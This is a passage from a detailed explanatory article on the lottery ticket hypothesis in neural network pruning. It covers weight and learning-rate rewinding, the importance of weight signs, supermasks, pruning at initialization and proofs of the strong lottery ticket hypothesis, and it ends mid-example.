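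Lenet's subnetwork was the only one that was stable from initialization, and the only one that matched the dense network from there. The other four began to match at about the point where they became stable. Frankle and Carbin had originally used warmup or a low learning rate on ResNet-20 and VGG-16 just to make IMP work, but consistent with this pattern, those settings also made the subnetworks stable from initialization.

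This is a correlation, and it holds only within limits. The dense ResNet-20 is unstable at the start and still trains to 91.7%, so instability does not prevent a network from learning well if it has enough weights. To see where the link holds, the researchers tested ResNet-20 and VGG-16 at many sparsities:

| | ResNet-20, weights left | VGG-16, weights left |
|---|---|---|
| Even randomly chosen subnetworks can match the dense network | Over 80% | Over 16.8% |
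| Only IMP subnetworks can match it | 80% to 13.4% | 16.8% to 1.2% |
| Stability and full accuracy arrive at about the same step | 51.2% to 13.4% | 6.9% to 1.5% |
| IMP subnetworks cannot match it from any step tested | Under 13.4% | Under 1.2% |

Stability is therefore not enough for the sparsest networks to match the dense network's accuracy, although their error does fall when they become stable. Random subnetworks of Lenet are another exception, because they are less accurate than the dense network even though their error rises only slightly along the line.

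The table also helps explain why the starting values hardly mattered in Liu and colleagues' VGG-16. That network kept 20% of its weights, which is within the range where even a random choice of connections can match the dense network.

### The revised hypothesis

Suppose that a dense network with starting weights W₀ reaches accuracy a* in T* steps, and that W_k stands for its weights after *k* steps. The lottery ticket hypothesis with rewinding then says that there are a step *k* and a mask *m* for which:

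- *k* ≪ T*: the step comes early in training.
- ‖m‖₁ ≪ |W₀|: the mask keeps only a small share of the weights.
- The subnetwork m ⊙ W_k reaches an accuracy of at least a* in at most T* − *k* further steps.

The original hypothesis required this at *k* = 0, so the new one is easier to satisfy. It also fits the lottery image less well, because by step *k* every surviving weight has been trained as part of the dense network and its value no longer comes only from a lucky draw. For this reason, Frankle and colleagues stopped calling rewound subnetworks "winning tickets" and call them "matching" instead.

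The rewinding point comes early in training, but the dense network has already made a good deal of its improvement in accuracy by then. At epoch 5, ResNet-50 sorts about 45% of the test images into the correct one of 1,000 classes, compared with 76% at the end of training. In ResNet-20 and VGG-16, however, the weights are still two to three times closer to their initial values than to their final ones when the subnetworks become stable.

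Rewinding undermines the hope of training a small network from the beginning, because even someone who knew the right mask in advance would have to train the dense network up to step *k* and would need enough memory to hold it. *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets* (2021) therefore describes rewinding as fundamentally different from the hypothesis's original research purpose.

Frankle and colleagues' ImageNet experiments gave good evidence for the revised claim but none for the original. They acknowledge that IMP may have missed winning tickets that exist at initialization.

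### Rewinding only the learning rate

Rewinding also turned out to be a good way to compress networks, which made it possible to ask whether returning to earlier weights is really what helps. Renda, Frankle and Carbin (2020), in *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning*, compared three ways of retraining a pruned network. Their ResNet-56 originally trained for 182 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.1 for the first 91, 0.01 for the next 45 and 0.001 after that. If the pruned network is to train for another 91 epochs, the methods differ as follows:

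| Method | Weights at the start of retraining | Learning rate during retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Final trained values | 0.001 throughout |
| Weight rewinding | Values from epoch 91 | 0.01, then 0.001 |
| Learning-rate rewinding | Final trained values | 0.01, then 0.001 |

Learning-rate rewinding repeats part of the schedule without undoing any training. If the earlier weights were essential, it should do worse than weight rewinding.

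Learning-rate rewinding did at least as well as weight rewinding in every setting. Both methods reached higher accuracy than fine-tuning on three image classifiers and GNMT, a translation network with 165 million weights. After eight rounds of pruning and learning-rate rewinding, ResNet-50 matched the dense network's accuracy on ImageNet with 16.8% of its weights left. Weight rewinding came close to learning-rate rewinding except in the most heavily pruned GNMT.

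This weakens one argument for the importance of early weights, since most of the gain over fine-tuning seems to come from the higher learning rates. Learning-rate rewinding produces an accurate sparse network by building on everything the dense network has learned. Weight rewinding, however, discards much of that training, sometimes 90% of it, and the subnetwork still recovers nearly the same accuracy. Renda and colleagues point out that the surviving weights therefore don't need many extra training steps, and that the mask is itself a valuable result of pruning.

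When the researchers pruned individual weights, rewinding the remaining ones to initialization once again reduced accuracy. Both methods reliably beat fine-tuning when they repeated between 25% and 90% of the original training schedule. When the researchers pruned whole channels, rewinding to initialization did not reduce accuracy, which agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that inherited weights matter little in that case.

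Both methods require a lot of training if they prune in rounds. Training ResNet-50 and then pruning it in eight full-length rounds takes 9 × 90 = 810 epochs. An earlier method that used reinforcement learning to choose how much to prune in each layer needed 376 epochs of retraining to reach slightly lower sparsity, not counting the computation used to tune the method and run its search.

### Language models

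Two of the experiments above involve language. Gale and colleagues trained their translation Transformer from random weights, so they were testing the original hypothesis, which failed. Renda and colleagues' results for GNMT give some support to the revised hypothesis, except at the highest sparsities.

Most later language models are trained in two stages. BERT, which Google released in 2018, first learns from large amounts of text by predicting missing words. Developers then add a small classifier with random weights and fine-tune the whole model on a task, such as judging whether a review is positive. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (2020), Chen and colleagues looked for winning tickets in the second stage. They pruned the pretrained model by magnitude and then fine-tuned what was left. According to *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*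 (2020), a parallel study of BERT, the pruned model performed about as well as the full one.

The subnetwork starts from weights that a dense model has already learned, and only the classifier is random, so this is not a lottery ticket result in the original sense. Fine-tuning alone resembles the original experiment, with pretrained weights in place of random ones. Pretraining and fine-tuning together look more like rewinding to a very late step, because most of the learning comes before the reset. The finding suggests that a task needs only some of what BERT has learned, but it does not show whether a small network could have learned the same things from a random start.

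Developers use reinforcement learning after pretraining to improve a language model's reasoning or to align its behaviour with human preferences. The method rewards good outputs and usually allows every weight to change. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) found that the updates affect only a small part of the model.

Here the word "subnetwork" means something else. Let θ be the pretrained weights, Δ the changes that training makes and *m* a mask that marks the weights that change. The model after reinforcement learning is

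θ + m ⊙ Δ,

whereas a lottery ticket begins as m ⊙ θ₀, with all other weights set to zero. Suppose that a model has a million weights and training changes 100,000 of them. The other 900,000 keep their pretrained values and continue to affect every output. Setting them to zero would remove most of the model. The changes are sparse, but the network remains dense, and it did not start from random weights. The finding is about how little a trained model has to change to acquire new behaviour, and it is neither a test of the original hypothesis nor of the version with rewinding.

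### Bayesian networks

Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, extended the lottery ticket experiments to Bayesian image classifiers, which learn a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single number. These distributions help show how uncertain a prediction is, but they require much more computation, so a smaller network that trains equally well would be especially useful.

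Representing each weight as a distribution also complicates pruning. One weight may have a small average but a wide distribution, while another has a larger average that is known precisely, and it is not obvious which is safer to remove. Kuhn and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend mainly on magnitude and only secondarily on the standard deviation, which measures the width of the distribution. They also examine a way of transplanting tickets between ordinary and Bayesian networks, which could avoid some of the computation needed to search for tickets in Bayesian networks, where the search is more demanding.

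## What a winning ticket carries: controls on mask, signs and initial values

As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept a winning ticket's mask but gave its weights new random starting values, and the network trained worse. The new values differed from the old ones in both sign and size, so later experiments changed signs, sizes and masks separately.

### Signs and sizes of the starting values

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues repeated the original experiments on Lenet and the three small convolutional networks. They kept each ticket's mask and replaced the starting values in three ways, first without regard to the original signs and then with each weight's original sign preserved. Suppose that three surviving weights started at 0.30, −0.20 and 0.10:

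| Replacement | Signs not preserved | Original signs preserved |
|---|---|---|
| New random values | −0.15, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.15, −0.25, 0.05 |
| The layer's own values, shuffled | −0.20, 0.10, 0.30 | 0.20, −0.10, 0.30 |
| One constant size for the whole layer | −0.20, −0.20, 0.20 | 0.20, −0.20, 0.20 |

Without the original signs, all three versions trained worse than the ticket. Preserving the signs improved all three, and the shuffled and constant versions then did about as well as the ticket. The constant version is the most informative because its starting sizes don't distinguish one weight from another. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the sign is the only crucial part of a starting value. They suggested that training works from almost any starting values with the right signs, but has difficulty moving a weight through zero.

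The overall scale of the initial values can also matter. *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win* (Evci, Ioannou and colleagues, 2020) points out that a common recipe draws a unit's starting weights with a variance of 2 divided by its number of inputs. If a unit has 1,000 inputs and the mask keeps 50, the recipe for the dense network gives a variance of 0.002, but the sparse unit needs 0.04. With the smaller variance, the signal fades as it passes through the layers.

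In a test on LeNet-5, a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, sparse networks at 95% sparsity were given new random initial values. They averaged 63.0% accuracy, with huge differences between runs, when the values were drawn at the scale used for the dense network, and 97.7% when the scale was adjusted for the missing connections. Lottery tickets reached 98.3%. A control that draws new values at the dense network's scale can therefore exaggerate the advantage of the original values.

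The scale of the initial values does not explain the results on signs, because the constant version used the same magnitudes with and without the original signs. Scale also had no effect on the final accuracy of ResNet-50, which rescales its activations during training. At 80% sparsity, ResNet-50 reached about 70.6% accuracy on ImageNet from new random values at either scale, and 75.8% from a ticket rewound to an early training step.

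### Signs that the network has to learn

In larger networks, the signs at random initialization are less useful. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, found that these signs were not enough for high accuracy in very sparse versions of ResNet-20. Signs from the later training step to which the network was rewound made up for some of the damage from shuffling the weights.

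Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Sign-In to the Lottery*, separated signs from sizes in ResNet-50 on ImageNet, at 90% sparsity. They took masks from three methods that use information from the dense network during training. AC/DC alternates between dense and sparse phases, RigL periodically swaps weak connections for new ones, and STR gradually pushes small weights to zero. They then trained each masked network again from different starting values:

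| Starting point | AC/DC | RigL | STR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: accuracy of the original method | 74.68% | 73.75% | 73.65% |
| Final signs, random sizes | 74.88% | 73.74% | 73.77% |
| Signs from epoch 10, random sizes | 73.97% | 73.32% | 71.70% |
| Final sizes, random signs | 70.94% | 72.40% | 68.35% |
| Random signs and sizes | 70.60% | 71.89% | 68.38% |

Initializing the weights with their final signs recovered the full accuracy, while using their final magnitudes barely improved on a random initialization. The network had learned most of the useful signs by epoch 10 and essentially all of them by epoch 30.

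About half of these signs changed during training, as many as one would expect if the starting signs had no relation to the final ones. The experiment therefore supports Zhou and colleagues' view that signs matter more than sizes, but not the idea that the useful signs come from a lucky initialization. ResNet-50 acquires them in the first epochs, which may be why rewinding to an early step works when resetting to the start does not.

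### Why a sparse network may fail to change a sign

Gadhikar and Burkholz (2024), in *Masks, Signs, And Learning Rate Rewinding*, studied the smallest network in which the problem occurs. It has one input *x* and one ReLU unit, and its output is

f(x) = a · max(wx, 0).

The correct output is max(x, 0), so the network needs *a* and *w* to be positive with a product of 1. They assumed that *a* and *w* start at the same size, which training by very small steps preserves. There are three ways to start with a wrong sign, and none of them leads to the solution:

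- If *w* is negative, the unit is active only when *x* is negative. The correct output there is zero, so training shrinks both weights toward zero and never sees the inputs on which the unit should respond.
- If *w* is positive and *a* is negative, training pushes *a* upward, as it should, but it also pushes *w* downward. Because they have the same size, they approach zero together, and the gradient vanishes before *a* can become positive.
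- If both are negative, the unit is again active only for negative inputs, and both weights shrink.

With random signs, the network therefore learns the task in only one case out of four.

When the unit has several inputs, of which only the first matters, it can be active for some examples in which the first input is positive, even if that input's weight starts out negative. Training can then correct the weight's sign, and pruning can later remove the irrelevant inputs. But resetting the surviving weight to its initial value brings back the wrong sign, and the network no longer has the extra inputs that helped to correct it. Learning-rate rewinding keeps the trained values, which preserves the correction. The sign of *a* still has to be right from the start, so this method succeeds in two of the four cases.

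The researchers then looked for the same pattern in ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet. They compared learning-rate rewinding with weight rewinding, which resets the weights to their values at an early training step. Under learning-rate rewinding, most signs changed in the early pruning rounds, when the network still had many weights, and then stayed the same. Under weight rewinding, many signs flipped back and forth from round to round.

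To test whether this caused the difference in accuracy, they gave the rewound network the mask and signs from learning-rate rewinding but still reset its weight magnitudes in every round. The network then matched the accuracy of learning-rate rewinding. When they randomly flipped 30% of the signs in each layer at 20% sparsity, both methods recovered on CIFAR-10, but neither fully recovered on CIFAR-100. When they flipped 80% of the signs at 83% sparsity, learning-rate rewinding at first suffered more on CIFAR-100 than weight rewinding did, and it returned to its normal accuracy only beyond 95% sparsity. This fits the explanation, since few spare weights remained to correct the signs.

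Learned signs would most benefit a sparse network that starts from random values, but transferring them to such a network has been difficult. *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) proposes a modified form of learning-rate rewinding to do this.

### Which weights the mask removes

The original procedure keeps the weights that are largest at the end of training. Zhou and colleagues compared this rule with eight others, including random choice. If w₀ is a weight's starting value and w₁ its trained value, three of the rules are:

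| Rule | Score | Score for a weight that goes from 0.30 to −0.40 | Score for a weight that goes from 0.50 to 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final size | \|w₁\| | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Increase in size | \|w₁\| − \|w₀\| | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| Distance moved | \|w₁ − w₀\| | 0.70 | 0.05 |

If only one of these two weights can stay, the final-size rule keeps the second and the other rules keep the first. Choosing weights by increase in size worked as well as choosing by final size, and slightly better in Conv-2 and Conv-4. Choosing by distance moved also produced subnetworks that matched the dense network. When a rule beat random choice, its opposite did worse than random. The mask therefore carries information from training, but more than one rule can extract it.

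Part of this information lies in the removed weights. Pruning sets a weight to zero and stops it from changing. To separate these two effects, Zhou and colleagues froze the removed weights at their starting values instead of zero. Accuracy fell, except at high levels of pruning, where keeping the starting values sometimes helped.

"Deconstructing Lottery Tickets" (Zhou et al., 2019) proposes that setting removed weights to zero works well because most of them were already heading there during training. It tests this by setting a removed weight to zero only if it had moved toward zero during training, and otherwise leaving it at its starting value. This rule matched the original procedure at low sparsity and beat it at high sparsity. Reversing the rule or choosing the zeros at random gave much lower accuracy. Applying a mask is therefore partly a form of training, because it moves many weights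 in the direction training would have moved them.

### Masks that work without training the weights

Zhou and colleagues found that a masked network can perform better than chance before any of its weights have changed, as expected if masking achieves part of what training does. They called masks with this effect supermasks. On handwritten digits, where guessing gives 10% accuracy, the ordinary mask raised an untrained Lenet's accuracy to almost 40%. A rule that also preferred weights whose sign had stayed the same during training raised it to about 80%.

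They then trained the masks directly. Each weight stayed at its random starting value but received an adjustable probability of being kept, and stochastic gradient descent adjusted the probabilities to lower the loss. The best results used starting weights of constant size, which the researchers scaled up to compensate for the missing ones:

| Network | Mask from the sign rule, original starting values | Same, constant sizes | Learned mask, constant sizes, scaled up | Ordinary training of the weights |
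|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenet | 79.3% | 86.3% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| Conv-2 | 22.3% | 37.4% | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| Conv-4 | 23.7% | 39.7% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| Conv-6 | 24.0% | 41.0% | 76.5% | 78.3% |

Each figure for a mask is the best across all the pruning levels tried, so the figures are somewhat inflated. The learned masks also require training, which uses the same labelled examples as ordinary training and adjusts one number per weight. They show that a random network contains subnetworks that perform well without changes to their weights, but finding one takes optimization. The learned masks removed between 7% and 89% of the weights, so these subnetworks were not always sparse.

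### Tickets return to the solution they came from

A ticket's mask comes from a trained network, so training the ticket might recover that network. Evci and colleagues tested this by comparing trained tickets with the pruned network their mask came from. They also trained networks with the same mask from new random initial values.

In ResNet-50 at 80% sparsity, the trained tickets ended up at a distance of 39 from the pruned network, compared with 216 for the networks that had started from random values. On the straight line between a trained ticket and the pruned network, the loss did not rise, whereas the other networks had a barrier in between. The tickets also behaved like the pruned network:

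| Sparse ResNet-50 networks | Average accuracy | Share of images on which two networks disagree | Accuracy of five combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets with the same mask | 75.73% | 8.9% | 76.27% |
| Same mask, random starting values | 71.16% | 20.4% | 74.05% |
| Networks pruned separately, each with its own mask | 75.65% | 16.2% | 77.80% |

Combining several networks helps only if they make different mistakes. The tickets made similar mistakes, so combining five of them gained about half a percentage point, while combining separately pruned networks gained over two.

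Evci and colleagues also measured gradient flow, the squared length of the gradient, which estimates how much the next step will lower the loss. Tickets had poor gradient flow at the start of training, much like other sparse networks. Their advantage therefore comes from starting close enough to a known solution for training to lead back to it. On this view, tickets succeed mostly because the pruning algorithm had already found that solution.

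This also helps explain the experiments on signs. Changing the starting values does little harm if training still leads to the same region, as it seemed to when Zhou and colleagues changed the sizes of the values but kept their signs. However, the explanation is hard to test independently unless we can predict which changes will take the network out of that region.

### The geometry of a mask

*Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Paul, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes more exactly what information a mask provides. A network with three weights can be represented as a point in three-dimensional space, with one axis for each weight. A mask that removes the second weight confines the network to the plane where that weight is zero. With millions of weights, a mask still picks out a flat slice of the space of possible weight values, and a sparser mask picks out a slice with fewer dimensions.

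A trained network sits in a region of weight values that give the same low error and can be reached from it along a straight line without the error rising. Paul and colleagues found that a round of IMP succeeds when the slice of weight values allowed by the new mask intersects this region. Retraining within the slice then returned the network to the region, but at the sparsity where IMP began to fail, the new solution lay outside it. This pattern held in residual networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, except in the first rounds, when a network has so many weights that training can find a good solution elsewhere.

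The mask indicates where a good solution lies, but training still has to reach it from the weights at an early step. To test how precise those starting weights must be, the researchers moved them in a random direction, by the same distance that the next round of pruning would have moved them. Whenever IMP worked, the displaced network trained to the same region as the original. Networks displaced at random initialization lacked this robustness, which is consistent with the failure of tickets in larger networks when their weights are reset to their initial values.

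#### Why IMP removes only some weights at a time

The same picture gives an estimate of how much one round of pruning can remove. Suppose that the error around a trained network with *D* weights forms a smooth bowl. Let *R* be the distance that pruning moves the network, and let rᵢ be the distance that it can move along the bowl's *i*-th axis before the error exceeds the permitted level. A random slice will probably meet the low-error region if its number of dimensions is greater than about

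d* = D − Σᵢ rᵢ² / (R² + rᵢ²).

In an example network with 100 weights and R = 1, suppose 60 directions are flat, with r = 3, and 40 are steep, with r = 0.5. Each flat direction contributes 9/10 to the sum, and each steep one contributes 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. The sum is 54 + 8 = 62, so d* is 38 and pruning can remove up to 62 weights. If the flat directions become steeper, with r = 1, each contributes only 0.5, so the sum falls to 38 and pruning can remove at most 38 weights.

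Paul and colleagues measured the curvature of real networks and found that it increased as the networks became sparser, which lowered the limit from round to round. The formula was good at predicting when random pruning would fail. Magnitude pruning could go slightly further, because the smallest weights tend to lie in flatter directions. Because the limit is higher in the early rounds, a faster schedule can remove more weights then. On CIFAR-100, this schedule reached the same sparsity in 7 rounds instead of 11.

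Retraining between rounds also serves to produce new small weights for the next round to remove. Weight rewinding and learning-rate rewinding both did this. Fine-tuning at a low learning rate left fewer small weights, so each further round of pruning moved the network farther in weight space.

Each solution connects to the next, but Paul and colleagues found a barrier on ImageNet between the earliest solution and the sparsest. Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, disputed that such barriers separate the dense solution from the tickets. Averaging the weights of two networks can produce a network whose activations vary too little from one input to another, and this alone raises its error. After correcting for this, they found only a small barrier between the dense solution and the tickets, even at 90% sparsity.

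### Moving a mask to another starting point

If a mask is specific to one region of weight space, we would expect it to fail with new starting values, because training from them leads to a different region. But the new region may be a rearranged copy of the old one. Swapping two units in a layer, together with all their connections, changes the position of the weights but not the network's output. For example, one network may detect vertical edges with its third unit and another with its eighth. A mask made for the first network would then keep the connections for edge detection at the third unit, when the second network needs them at the eighth.

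Adnan and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. Train two dense networks, A and B, from different random values.
2. Use IMP to find a mask for A.
3. Match each unit in A with the unit in B whose activations resemble its own most closely across the training images.
4. Rearrange A's mask according to these matches.
5. Return B to an early training step and train it under the rearranged mask.

At 90% sparsity, the rearranged mask did better than the original one, but not as well as A's own ticket:

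| Network and data | Dense network | A's own ticket | B with the rearranged mask | B with A's mask as it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 92.76% | 91.15% | 89.38% | 88.68% |
| ResNet-20 at four times the width, CIFAR-100 | 78.37% | 75.35% | 72.48% | 71.05% |

Rearranging the mask closed 28% of the gap to the ticket in the first row and 33% in the second. Finding the best match for every layer is computationally very hard, so Adnan and colleagues used an approximation. They argue that the remaining gap comes from imperfect matches, and wider networks did have both better matches and a smaller gap. On ImageNet, where they matched units using only a small part of the data, rearranging the mask raised accuracy by nearly 2 percentage points at high sparsity, but accuracy remained well below the ticket's.

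Despite the paper's title, neither the tickets nor the rearranged masks worked well when the weights were reset to their random initialization. The method also requires two dense training runs, so it saves no training compute. It is useful because it shows that a mask depends partly on how a network happens to have arranged its units. This is compatible with the conclusion of *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) that a ticket is a mask together with its initial values.

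### Choosing a mask before training

All these masks come from trained networks. Pruning at initialization tries to choose one beforehand, so that training can be sparse from the first step. SNIP, which Lee, Ajanthan and Torr published in 2019, uses the gradient on some training examples. If wⱼ is the starting value of weight *j* and gⱼ is the gradient of the loss with respect to it, the score is

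sⱼ = |wⱼ gⱼ| / Σₖ |wₖ gₖ|.

The product wⱼgⱼ of a weight and its gradient estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero, and SNIP keeps the weights with the highest scores. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 ranks above a weight of 0.05 with a gradient of 1, because the products are 0.10 and 0.05.

GraSP chooses which weights to prune so as to preserve gradient flow. SynFlow uses no data and removes weights over many rounds while keeping signals flowing through the network.

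In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues took masks from methods that prune at initialization and shuffled them within each layer. This changed which weights each layer kept but not how many, and accuracy did not fall. The methods were evidently good at choosing how many weights to keep in each layer, rather than which ones. In *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* (2020), Su, Chen and colleagues likewise found that "random tickets", whose connections are chosen at random, could do as well as tickets from these methods.

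Paul and colleagues report that applying an IMP mask at the rewinding step leads to lower error than applying a random mask or removing the weights that are smallest at that step.

Gadhikar and colleagues compared random masks with AC/DC for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and also tried to help the sparse network change its signs. Their method, Sign-In, replaces every weight with the product of two adjustable numbers, which alters how fast different weights move:

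| Sparsity | Random mask | Random mask with Sign-In | AC/DC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 73.87% | 74.12% | 75.83% |
| 90% | 71.56% | 72.19% | 74.75% |
| 95% | 68.72% | 69.38% | 72.59% |

The 71.56% at 90% sparsity is within the range that the learned masks achieved from random starting values, 68.38% to 71.89%. A better mask alone therefore helps little in this network. A method that works before training would also have to supply the signs, and so far only training with information from the dense network has done that. Gadhikar and colleagues proved that, in the one-unit example, rewriting the weights in this way cannot fully replace the extra inputs.

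Letting the mask change during training is a more successful alternative. RigL starts with a sparse network and regularly replaces its smallest weights with connections that have large gradients. Evci and colleagues report 74.4% accuracy for ResNet-50 at 80% sparsity, compared with 72.0% for a small dense network with about as many weights. But RigL needs five times as many training steps to match the full dense network.

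### Is the hypothesis of practical use?

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, use the lottery ticket hypothesis as an example of a surprising result with little direct relevance to practice. They reason that the dense network must be trained first, the effect is sensitive to training settings, progress in identifying tickets in advance has been limited, and the savings on current hardware are uncertain. They also cite a 2023 interview in which Frankle said he no longer thought people should work on lottery tickets as a research area, though he thought the original lottery ticket paper still had lessons for how to do science.

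The results on pruning before training support this criticism. Arora and Teuscher's faster method from 2025 weakens it only a little, because it also needs some dense training first.

Jeffares and van der Schaar still credit the research with improving the general understanding of sparsity and training, and with influencing methods that store weights at lower precision or fine-tune only a few of them. This influence is hard to establish, since Han and colleagues had already shown in 2015 that removing most of a network's weights need not reduce its accuracy. A better defence is that some of the experiments were not meant to improve efficiency. Adnan and colleagues say they wanted to understand how tickets work, and what researchers have learned about signs applies to sparse training in general.

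### What this means for the lottery ticket conjecture

Under the lottery ticket conjecture, training a dense network succeeds by picking out a well-initialized subnetwork. Some writers on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue intended goals, have used a stronger version. In *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021), John Wentworth discussed Daniel Kokotajlo's description, in which a random network already contains a subnetwork that is decent at the task, and training strengthens it while weakening the others.

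Wentworth found this implausible for hard tasks, because networks are not large enough to contain, say, a dog detector by chance. He suggested replacing the subnetworks with the set of functions that a network can reach through small changes to its weights. If θ₀ stands for the starting weights and Δ for the changes, these functions have the form

f(x; θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + Δ · ∇f(x; θ₀).

Training would then select a solution from this set, without needing a subnetwork that already works.

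Supermasks lend Kokotajlo's version some support. A randomly initialized, untrained Conv-6 contained a subnetwork that classified 76.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. But finding that subnetwork required a separate search over masks, and the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training strengthens it.

The signs in ResNet-50 are evidence against both versions. A subnetwork that was good from the start, or merely well initialized, should keep more than half of its starting signs, and the one in ResNet-50 did not. The result also fits poorly with Wentworth's proposal, because a weight that changes sign has moved by more than its starting size, which is not a small change. His description may fit later training better, since few signs changed after epoch 10.

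The conjecture also attributes the advantage of large networks to the number of candidate subnetworks they contain. In Gadhikar and Burkholz's one-unit example, extra weights instead help training correct the sign of the one weight that matters, and pruning can then remove them. Only one input is relevant, so the additional inputs offer no alternative winning tickets. The example shows that a dense network can train better than a sparse one without containing more good tickets, though a single unit cannot show how often this happens in real networks.

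Tickets return to the pruned solution, but this doesn't show whether the conjecture is true, because the mask was made from that solution. Another test would be to remove a known ticket's weights from the dense network before training. If the network then failed to learn, that would support the conjecture. But if it learned just as well, a defender could argue that another ticket had been trained instead, since the conjecture assumes that there are many. A testable version would need a prediction of which subnetwork will be trained, or of how many good ones a network of a given size should contain.

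## Theorems about subnetworks of random networks

Zhou and colleagues had shown that a learned mask can make an untrained network classify small images well. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, tried the same on ImageNet. In a random Wide ResNet-50, which has more channels than a standard ResNet-50, they found a subnetwork that classified 73.3% of the images correctly with its weights unchanged, matching the accuracy of a trained ResNet-34. Within a year, three groups had proved that every sufficiently large random network contains such subnetworks and had worked out how large it needs to be.

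### Edge-popup

Edge-popup, the search method of Ramanujan and colleagues, gives every weight a positive score and adjusts the scores while keeping the weights fixed. The network uses only the highest-scoring weights in each layer, for example the top 30%.

Gradient descent can't adjust such scores directly. A tiny change in a score hardly ever changes which weights are in the top 30%, so the true gradient is zero. Edge-popup therefore computes the gradient as if the score itself multiplied the weight. If a unit *u* with activation Z_u feeds a unit *v* through the weight w_uv, the score becomes

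s_uv − α · (∂L/∂I_v) · w_uv Z_u,

where α is the learning rate, L is the loss and I_v is the total input to *v*. Suppose that Z_u is 2 and the weight is −0.3, so the connection contributes −0.6. If the loss rises with *v*'s input at a rate of 0.5, a lower input would help, and with α = 0.1 the score goes up by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.03. The same rule applies to weights outside the current subnetwork, so a connection that would have helped many times in a row eventually replaces another one.

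Zhou and colleagues had drawn a new random mask at every training step. Ramanujan and colleagues suspected that this makes the gradient too noisy in a large network, which practically never draws the same subnetwork twice. Their own results on ImageNet, with 30% of the weights left, were:

| Network | Weights left | Normally distributed weights | Equal sizes, random signs | Trained dense network |
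|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.6 million | 61.71% | 68.6% | 76.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 20.6 million | 67.95% | 73.3% | 78.1% |

The subnetwork matches ResNet-34, which has 21.8 million weights, only when all the weights in a layer have the same magnitude. With the usual normal distribution, it falls more than five points short. ResNet-34 is also smaller than the Wide ResNet-50 that contains the subnetwork, and a trained Wide ResNet-50 is almost five points better. On CIFAR-10, which is easier, a subnetwork of a sufficiently widened Conv-6 did match the trained dense version of the same network.

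Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was highest when 30% to 70% of the weights were kept. Ramanujan and colleagues explained this by the number of available masks. For example, there are 252 ways to keep five weights out of ten but only ten ways to keep nine. Widening a network also raised accuracy when the number of weights kept stayed the same, so having more weights to choose from helps in itself.

### The strong lottery ticket hypothesis

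Ramanujan and colleagues conjectured that a large enough random network contains an untrained subnetwork as accurate as a trained network with the same number of weights. This conjecture became known as the strong lottery ticket hypothesis. The proofs require the subnetwork to give nearly the same output as a target network, which is stricter than matching its accuracy.

Let *f* be the target, *g* a larger random network and g_m what is left of *g* under a mask *m*. Choose an error ε and a failure probability δ. If *g* is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ it has the following property: for every target *f* of a given width and depth, there is a mask *m* such that

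‖f(x) − g_m(x)‖ ≤ ε for every input x with ‖x‖ ≤ 1.

The target can be a trained network, in which case the subnetwork matches its behaviour to within the error ε. A single draw of *g* contains such a subnetwork for every target, whatever task the target was trained for.

The main theorems also require that no layer of the target can lengthen a vector. Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020) show in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need* that, without this limit, in the worst case small errors grow from layer to layer and the precision needed for each weight becomes exponentially finer with depth.

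### The first proof

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, gave the first proof. It copies the target one weight at a time. To copy a weight *w* through a layer of ReLU units, they used the identity

wx = ReLU(wx) − ReLU(−wx).

For w = 0.64 and x = 0.5, the first term is 0.32 and the second is zero. For x = −0.5, the first is zero and the second is 0.32, so their difference is −0.32. Two hidden units are therefore enough, one for positive inputs and one for negative. Each layer of the target becomes two layers, so the random network has to be twice as deep.

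The random network needs enough hidden units for some pair to have nearly the right weights by chance, and the mask removes the rest. Orseau and colleagues restate the cost for a target with ℓ layers of *n* units. Every added layer needs

n² · ⌈(64 ℓ² n³ / ε²) · log(2n²ℓ/δ)⌉

units. With three layers of 100 units, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this comes to about nine quadrillion units per added layer. The bound is polynomial, which was the theoretical point, but it can't explain why Ramanujan and colleagues succeeded with networks only a few times larger than the ones they matched.

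Malach and colleagues also showed that being able to cut single connections is essential. In a random network with one hidden layer, removing whole units is about as powerful as leaving the hidden layer random and training only the output weights. Networks trained this way can't efficiently approximate even one ReLU unit.

### Adding up random numbers

Waiting for one random number to land near the target is wasteful, because several random numbers can add up to it. Take a target weight of 0.640 and these ten values between −1 and 1:

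0.412, −0.735, 0.871, −0.268, 0.153, −0.594, 0.331, 0.947, −0.081, −0.869

The closest single value is 0.412, which is off by 0.228. The best subset is much closer:

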